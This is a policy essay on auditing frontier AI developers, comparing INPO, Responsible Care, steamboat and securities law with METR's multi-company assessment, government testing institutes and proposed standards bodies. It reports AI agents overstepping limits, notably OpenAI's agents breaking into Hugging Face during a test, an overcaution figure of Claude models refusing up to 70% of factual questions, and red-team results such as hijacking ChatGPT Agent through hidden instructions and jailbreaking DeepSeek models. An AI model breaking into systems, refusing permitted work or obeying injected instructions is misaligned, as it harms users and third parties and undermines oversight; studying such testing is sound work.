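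Customers and voters never saw the grades, so they could not treat silence as bad news. But Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the plants' owners against damage and lost output, looked at the grades at INPO's office and charged plants with better grades less. It also required its members to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. No utility ever tried to leave INPO, and one that did would probably have risked losing its insurance. In terms of the example, a utility that refused would have lost far more than 1.

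A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also backed INPO. From late 1984, INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Executives at other utilities now knew that a bad report could end their careers. INPO and the NRC still work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

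INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, or slightly under $1 million per reactor. The per-reactor figure is close to the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues expect for an AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer. INPO could match the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually cannot, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

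Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer over INPO's first thirty years. Nobody can say exactly how much of that was due to INPO, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and the utilities had their own reasons to improve. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some INPO inspections as too lenient and asked whether a body the industry pays for can be impartial.

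### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry also needed to repair its reputation. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, most people did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived near a plant. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found that trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public regarded as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

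In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made the Responsible Care programme compulsory for all members. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste but set no target for the amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but by the time of the main study of the programme it had expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

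That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. It covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

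Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of size s would normally emit in each sector and year:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Each plant's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus E*, so a positive figure meant it was dirtier than comparable plants. The study averaged these figures for each company and compared companies in the programme with those outside it.

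Members tended to be large, well-known companies that concentrated on chemicals. This fits Olson's argument, since such companies had the most to lose from a bad collective reputation. But members also tended to be dirtier than comparable companies, as one would expect if some joined to avoid scrutiny. King and Lenox say a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless firms look alike.

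In King and Lenox's simpler comparison, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. A stricter comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, showed no significant effect either way, but it was a weak test because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed members' progress, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other companies.

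The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half. After the programme began, members improved about as fast as before, while non-members improved faster, perhaps because campaigners and officials turned their attention to companies outside the programme. The codes also cover more than emissions, so members may have done better on other matters, such as accidents.

The industry changed the programme after the years that King and Lenox studied. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party verification.

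King and Lenox compare the programme with INPO. Nuclear power had fewer companies, which competed less because the government regulated them. INPO sent inspectors who understood the work, whereas chemical companies graded themselves. The NRC could punish a bad plant, and they quote Rees's description of it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox suggest that effective self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it. Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, but they are consistent with the example, in which members do little unless somebody can observe their work and penalize poor work.

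### Shared arrangements in frontier AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. Developers have tried several ways of working together, but none yet has both inspections and penalties like INPO's.

| Arrangement | Who took part | What they shared | Penalty for refusing or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's member firms | Information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | None known; the agreement is voluntary |
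| Cross-evaluation, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to each other's released models | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with METR as assessor | Access to internal models and non-public information | None; a company could leave without anyone outside knowing |
| Proposed standards authority, September 2026 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Plans for common rules on tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |

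The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, works mainly on methods and information. Its *FMF Information-Sharing* describes the 2025 information-sharing agreement, under which a member might, for example, warn the others about a new way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) also describes a proposal to sort the results of biological safety tests into information for the public, for trusted experts only, and for nobody outside the company.

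The agreement resembles INPO's private website more than its inspections, since the members decide what to pass on. Such warnings are much cheaper to provide than an audit, so free riding is a smaller problem, but they help the public only indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum's own *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues against confusing information sharing with incident reporting, because the two serve different purposes.

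In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some of the models' safeguards so that the tests could run. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o was more willing than the Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

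The exchange showed that direct competitors could test each other and publish unflattering results. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to trust a rival with a secret product or risk delaying a launch. Either could have declined to do it again. Elon Musk of xAI has since proposed that developers test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate. Testing before release would make the results more useful, but a tester could learn a rival's secrets, and would gain sales if it delayed the launch by exaggerating a danger. A body that sells no models would not have that conflict of interest.

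METR took that role in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nearest the AI industry has come to an INPO inspection of several companies. Each of the four developers gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The developers also answered questions about how they used AI internally, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four. It assessed the companies over four weeks, rather than a single model before launch, and tentatively plans to do so again in late 2026.

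The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections. But they could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR pointed out a removal only if it considered the fact highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that its need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced what it objected to, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central.

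Any of the companies could also have left without explanation at any time before approving its disclosures. Readers can't tell whether a fifth developer declined to take part, withdrew or was never invited, so they can't treat a company's absence as bad news. The right to leave without explanation may have been necessary to get four competitors to agree to a first attempt, but it also removed the mildest available penalty for not taking part.

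METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, whereas INPO told every chief executive how each plant had done. A future assessor could privately share every developer's grades with all the developers' chief executives. The companies might accept this more readily than public grades, though it would have little effect unless the executives cared what their rivals thought of them.

### The plan for a standards authority

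In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

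According to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (Li, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define what developers' earlier voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. The planners had not settled whether it would run tests itself, partly because CAISI, the American government's institute, already does some of this testing.

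The companies had first wanted federal involvement. Li reports that the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. Fladgate reports that Zuckerberg has argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In terms of the example, he thinks any audit worth having saves its developer more than it costs. That may be true for faults that drive customers away, but it is less likely for harm to strangers or to the industry's reputation.

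Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. But FINRA's power comes from the law. Most brokers have to join it, it can fine them or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A body with FINRA's structure but no legal backing would be closer to Responsible Care. It could still do better than that programme if it used independent inspectors, and certifying auditors would be a step towards that. But a developer that disliked its auditor's findings might be able to leave the body.

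Developers could face a modest penalty for breaking public promises. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish developers that break the public commitments they made with the White House in 2026. That would discourage those developers from breaking their commitments, but companies that never made any would not face the penalty.

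According to Li, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The chemical industry's experience supports that suspicion. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving their public image instead of their conduct.

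### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If five developers jointly pay for a biology test, customers probably lose nothing. But if the five agree to delay every new model by four weeks, or to cut off a rival that refuses an audit, customers have less to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Cutting off rivals that refuse audits would stop free riding, but it is also the part of a shared body most likely to break the law.

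Antitrust concerns have limited cooperation in other industries. King and Lenox partly attribute the chemical association's weak control over its members to antitrust rules. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, reformers proposed an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* observed that joint action raises sharper antitrust concerns for oil companies than for regulated utilities, and that oil companies would legitimately worry about exposing proprietary information. AI developers resemble oil companies in both respects.

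Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and that people could see this as "moat digging". He has reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow down would save the leading companies some of the cost of competing, whether or not it improved safety. A waiver could reduce that risk by covering only tests, incident reports and the response to a failed test, and by excluding prices, customers and any general agreement on the pace of development.

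Another solution is for an outsider to impose the penalty. An insurer can refuse cover, a government can refuse to buy, and a regulator can order a company to stop, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. The developers would then only have to pay for the tests and supply the evidence. An independent body can also make the judgments. King and Lenox cite the American film industry, whose trade association leaves ratings to a separate board.

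### Standards that shut out new companies

Li reports a fear that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who publish their weights for anyone to use. Three leading companies would help decide which models count as "frontier" and what tests they must pass. They could, perhaps without meaning to, write rules that suit the way they already work. For example, a rule could require developers to monitor how customers use their models, which is easy for a company that runs its model on its own servers but nearly impossible for one whose users have downloaded the weights.

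Audits may also be harder for small developers to afford. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single AAL-1 audit would cost 3% to 6% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 million, but a tiny fraction of a leading company's. Defenders of the plan can reply that the rules would apply only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. Li reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta and many open-model developers in the first round of assessments, though those developers could come under the standards if their models became capable enough.

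An accident at an exempt company could still damage the reputation of every member, so incumbents have a safety reason to want strong newcomers inside the system, as well as a selfish reason to make membership expensive. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a demand that newcomers join, but the terms of membership offer some evidence. INPO charged each utility according to the number of reactors it owned. An AI body could charge by revenue, give smaller developers a vote on the standards, and let them choose how to show that a model meets a safety target. If the founders insisted on equal fees and kept all the votes, Ferguson's description would be harder to dispute.

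## Why do developers let government institutes test their models?

Government institutes already do some of the testing that the planned standards authority might take on. The two best known are UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which the US government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. No British or American law requires developers to give either institute a model, but both have tested models from leading companies before release.

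### The British institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statute of its own, and it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It says it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

The institute works closely with the rest of the British government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers that cooperate with the institute therefore reach many of the officials who might regulate them.

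### The American centre

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had renegotiated the two older agreements and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

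xAI's signature is notable, because the company had been inconsistent with private assessors. A government can apparently attract developers that customers and rivals have not. Meta does not appear in the announcement.

The centre has little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, and it is also spending a $10 million loan over two years, so it has about $15 million this year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The institute also notes that the plan is not legally binding. In June, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

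The centre's independence is also in doubt. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings to please the industry.

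| | UK AISI | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own |
| Money | £66 million a year | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total, per Transformer |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
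| Reports on models | Publishes some | None of its own since June 2026 |

### How voluntary is it?

In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to do more when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

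The order was a compromise. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump had rejected a stronger draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

But the government has other powers. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A developer might therefore cooperate with testers hoping to avoid worse treatment, though Anthropic's experience gives little reason to expect this to work. Anthropic had worked with the American centre since 2024, and the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer found that these tests had little influence on the decision, which depended mostly on a struggle among presidential advisers and business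 leaders.

### What a government can offer

To test the claim that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, a private evaluator can ask it difficult virology questions, but may not know which step has defeated real terrorists. Intelligence officials may know this and have good reason not to tell anyone outside the government. They can ask the model about that step in a secure facility and judge the answer there. The American agreements allow for classified testing, and experts from several agencies can take part.

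The institutes also charge no fee. This removes part of the cost, c, in the earlier example, but probably not the largest part, because the developer still loses time and exposes secrets. In return, skilled attackers test its model and tell it about weaknesses before criminals find them. OpenAI evidently values this, because it has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

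A government can also be a large customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that three days after the executive order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Developers may find it easier to sell to officials who already know their models, but there is no public evidence that a contract has depended on testing.

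Confidentiality probably makes government tests more attractive to developers too. If an institute finds a serious fault and tells only the developer, the developer can fix it without losing customers. But customers then learn nothing from the test, and they cannot treat a developer's silence as bad news. So government testing can become common without giving careful developers much commercial advantage over careless ones.

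### What developers fear in return

Developers may worry that government testing will delay their releases. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Part of that period may overlap with the developer's own final tests.

Developers also have to answer questions, and the Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing ones about a model's design, training data and test results. It warns that if government systems hold such details about many models, they may become a target for hackers.

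Voluntary tests could also lead to compulsory ones. The law firm Ropes & Gray argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order, though voluntary in form, creates substantial machinery for reviewing models before release. A later administration would need new legal authority to make developers take part, but it would not have to design the tests from scratch.

Developers and the public also have trouble judging whether the process is fair. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House said on August 3 that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document or the metrics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based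 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so outsiders cannot catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies.

### The ChatGPT Agent tests

In September 2025, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of government testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and run programs on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to help it understand the system, and then attacked the version that OpenAI released in July.

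Testers at CAISI, the American institute, found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other defences would block an attack. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique that hijacks AI agents through hidden instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

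UK AISI instead tested whether users could get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It had much deeper access, including to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without refusal training and the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitor. OpenAI could also switch off individual layers of protection so the testers could examine the others. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, training its filters further and changing how it enforced its policies.

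These results show why a developer might welcome the tests, but the account comes from OpenAI, the company that benefited. The flaws were also ones it could fix quickly. A voluntary arrangement would come under far more strain if testers found that a model was too dangerous to release.

Since then, UK AISI seems to have been more productive than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some findings only in secret, so the comparison is not conclusive.

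Money may also affect what testers find. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that tests with small computing budgets can understate a model's hacking abilities, and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If so, even $84 million may be too little for the American centre, because IFP sets the computing budget at only 8% of staff and overhead costs.

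### What the institutes do not examine

The institutes mostly examine models and their safeguards. Executive Order 14409 is even narrower, since a model's hacking ability alone determines whether the order covers it. A developer could cooperate fully with government testers without revealing who approved a release, whether managers ignored a warning, or how its staff use a more capable model internally.

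Brundage and colleagues call this kind of gap an "abstraction error". For instance, the ChatGPT Agent tests could show that a filter failed, but not whether OpenAI's managers would have postponed the launch if they had known.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions. They include running drills, using independent external auditors, and starting or resuming training only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies do not check whether developers follow this advice.

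### Should public or private bodies run the tests?

Governments could do all the testing themselves or leave it to private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine American industries and inspection systems, including aircraft certification, financial audits and medical software, to find a rule for who should do the testing. They divided each audit into three stages: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence.

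Stein and colleagues begin by asking how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the evidence is sensitive, claims are expensive to verify, the risks are uncertain, or failure could badly hurt outsiders. In aviation, where criticality is high, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. When criticality is low, Stein and colleagues give more weight to efficiency, meaning who already has the staff, skills and access or could most easily acquire them. They then match auditors to each stage.

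One proposal is for public bodies to take part directly in critical tests of frontier models, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of security and company governance, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

The nine cases show what governments have done, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits were effective. They assumed that a system is good if its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Nine cases from one country are also too few to show that criticality caused the differences.

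Their rule fits some of what has happened in AI. Governments test for weapons and hacking risks, where the evidence is sensitive and outsiders could suffer most, while accounting firms check ordinary data security. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, is a mixed case. The company Scale AI developed it with the American centre and collected evidence, while the government gained a tool for judging risk. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem and found that they got about half the answers right. Models also answered most of the questions that they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

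Stein and colleagues' reasoning fits other cases less well. It implies that a public body should have been closely involved in investigating OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, because the investigation involved sensitive evidence, high costs and harm to an outside company. OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research instead. While access is voluntary, the developer chooses its examiner, and it may prefer one that cannot later regulate it.

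The rule also overstates how independent public bodies are. An official whose salary does not depend on developers can still lose the job for political reasons, as the American centre's director did. Stein and colleagues distinguish between public and private auditors, but whether a body can publish a finding without permission also matters. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make the centre a supervisor of private auditors, much like the public body that oversees radio testing. That would require fewer government testers, but the centre would still need protection from political pressure.

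### Shared tests among allies

A developer that sells worldwide would rather be tested once than separately in each country. The international network of institutes could eventually make this possible if its members accepted one another's results. Some countries also cooperate in pairs, such as Britain and Australia, which have agreed to share findings and develop common testing practice, and may exchange staff, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*.

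The network has so far concentrated on whether different institutes can run the same test in the same way. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers, and its ability in several languages. A second exercise, published in 2025, used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the grades AI systems gave the answers did not always match those of human reviewers. Test results in English may therefore poorly predict how a model behaves in Kenya or Japan.

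A third exercise examined AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private data, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants were more interested in methodological problems than in the scores.

All three exercises used publicly available models, so they did not show whether a developer would let ten governments examine a secret model together. A joint examination would avoid repeated tests but create more opportunities for a leak.

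### Testing in China

China makes some testing compulsory, although for different purposes. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services can influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. A company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside body, and officials can then test the service before accepting the registration.

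Many of the risks on the list concern political content, discrimination and privacy. Passing is little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or escape human control. That may be why Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside safety testing of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models before release, even though Chinese companies face a stricter entry requirement than American ones.

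Foreign governments can examine many Chinese models without permission because the developers publish the weights. CAISI did so with DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreaking method, the most secure DeepSeek model they tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. But CAISI belongs to a department whose mission is to promote American business, so a Chinese official would have reason to doubt the comparison. CAISI also could not test models that DeepSeek had not released.

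### Why rivals need stronger proof

Allies can often accept an incomplete report, because they have little reason to deceive one another and would damage a valuable relationship if they did. A rival state might gain a military advantage by hiding its most capable model and offering a weaker one for inspection, so the other side has to ask whether it has seen everything.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting for years. In response, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must provide more information and allow inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors can also collect dust to check for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

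The American and British institutes still work much as the IAEA did before 1991, since they test the models that developers declare. That is reasonable for cooperating with a company that wants to find its own faults, but not for an agreement between the United States and China. Such an agreement would require checking chips and buildings, with assurance closer to AAL-4, the highest level.

Even then, inspectors could not account for model weights the way they account for nuclear material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it can weigh a country's stock to see whether that much is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so checking the original would not reveal the copy.

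## When do legislatures make audits compulsory?

In the earlier example with five developers, nobody bought an audit until refusing carried a penalty. A legislature can impose that penalty on every company at once. Congress did so for steamboats in 1838 and 1852, and in 1933 and 1934 for companies that sell shares to the public. By the end of 2026, Illinois was the only American state with such a law for frontier AI.

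### Steamboat inspection

According to an official estimate from 1848, some 230 boiler explosions on American steamboats had killed about 2,500 people since 1816. Some operators tried to reassure the public without being legally required to. In the 1820s, lines on the Hudson River offered "safety barges", which steamers towed so that passengers could travel at a distance from the boiler. Unlike corrosion in an ordinary boiler, a barge was something passengers could see for themselves.

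An explosion on the steamboat *Aetna* in New York harbor in 1824 led to a bill in Congress, which failed. From 1830 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to burst boilers in experiments, and it later proposed rules for building and inspecting them. President Martin Van Buren asked Congress for a law in December 1837. The *Moselle* and the *Pulaski* exploded in the spring and summer of 1838, together killing probably more than 200 people, and Congress passed an act that July.

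The 1838 act required hulls to be inspected every year and boilers every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid them a fee for each certificate. But the act didn't specify how to examine a boiler or what an inspector had to know. A careless inspection therefore satisfied the law, and boiler explosions continued.

Boat owners and their allies in Congress opposed stricter rules, arguing that an owner already had every reason to protect an expensive boat. Zuckerberg now makes a similar argument about AI developers. Senator Robert Stockton of New Jersey objected that regulation took a man's property out of his control. Congress passed stricter rules over their objections in 1852, after another series of disasters.

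The new act required inspectors to test each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors were now salaried officials under nine supervisors appointed by the president. They licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke those licences. Deaths from explosions on passenger boats then fell sharply, while freight boats and tugs, which the act exempted, continued to explode. The comparison is rough, since the exempt boats differed in other ways, but it suggests that the new act worked better than the first because it specified a test and had qualified people to carry it out.

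### The securities acts of 1933 and 1934

The stock market crash of 1929 and the depression that followed ruined millions of investors. A House committee reported in 1933 that about half of the $50 billion in securities sold since the First World War had proved worthless. Senate hearings led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora exposed how banks had sold bad bonds to their customers.

Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already paid for outside audits, and in January 1933 the exchange announced that it would require one from new applicants. The requirement did not cover companies that sold shares elsewhere. An audited company could also decide what to tell its shareholders about the audit.

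The Securities Act of 1933 made it illegal to sell a new issue of securities to the public without a registration statement that included accounts certified by an independent accountant. Investors could sue the accountant as well as the company if the accounts were misleading, which gave accountants a reason to be careful. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require audited reports every year and remove a company's shares from trading.

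Investment bankers warned that the liability rules would stop companies from raising capital, and Congress softened them in 1934. Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, led the campaign against the second act. Accountants were more favourable. In 1933 Arthur Carter, who headed their society in New York, urged senators to leave the audits to his profession, and answered "Our conscience" when one asked who would audit the auditors.

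Congress could assign audits to accountants because thousands of them were already doing audits, using largely shared methods. Frontier AI in 2026 is more like the steamboat industry in 1838, because legislators can require inspections but there are few inspectors and no agreed test.

### Do mandates follow disasters?

Both histories fit the common belief that legislatures act only after a catastrophe, but they don't prove it, because a search for famous mandates will mostly find ones that followed famous disasters. It will also miss the disasters that led to no mandate. In a hypothetical case where 18 of 20 audit mandates followed a disaster, but 200 disasters occurred in the same period, only 9% of the disasters led to a mandate.

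Legislatures have sometimes waited years after disasters before acting. Congress passed the first steamboat act 14 years after the *Aetna* explosion. Factory boilers exploded every few days in the 1850s, yet Massachusetts waited until 1907, two years after the Brockton explosion, to set up a board that wrote detailed boiler rules. The disasters of 1838 may have affected when the steamboat law passed more than whether it passed, because Van Buren had already asked for one.

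Illinois, by contrast, required AI audits before any AI accident had killed people on the scale of a steamboat explosion. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement on July 6, 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face days later. The main federal audit bill also began before the break-in, as a draft published in June. A warning may have been enough to prompt lawmakers to act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a remarkable shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities.

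A law written soon after an accident can also miss its cause. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and systems that are offered to third parties. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

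### State laws on frontier AI

California's legislature passed the first American audit mandate for frontier AI in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom argued that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous.

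SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. A developer that used no outside assessors could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would also have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the final bill.

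Similarly, an early version of New York's RAISE Act required annual outside audits, but the law that takes effect in January 2027 does not. It requires much the same disclosures as California's law, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

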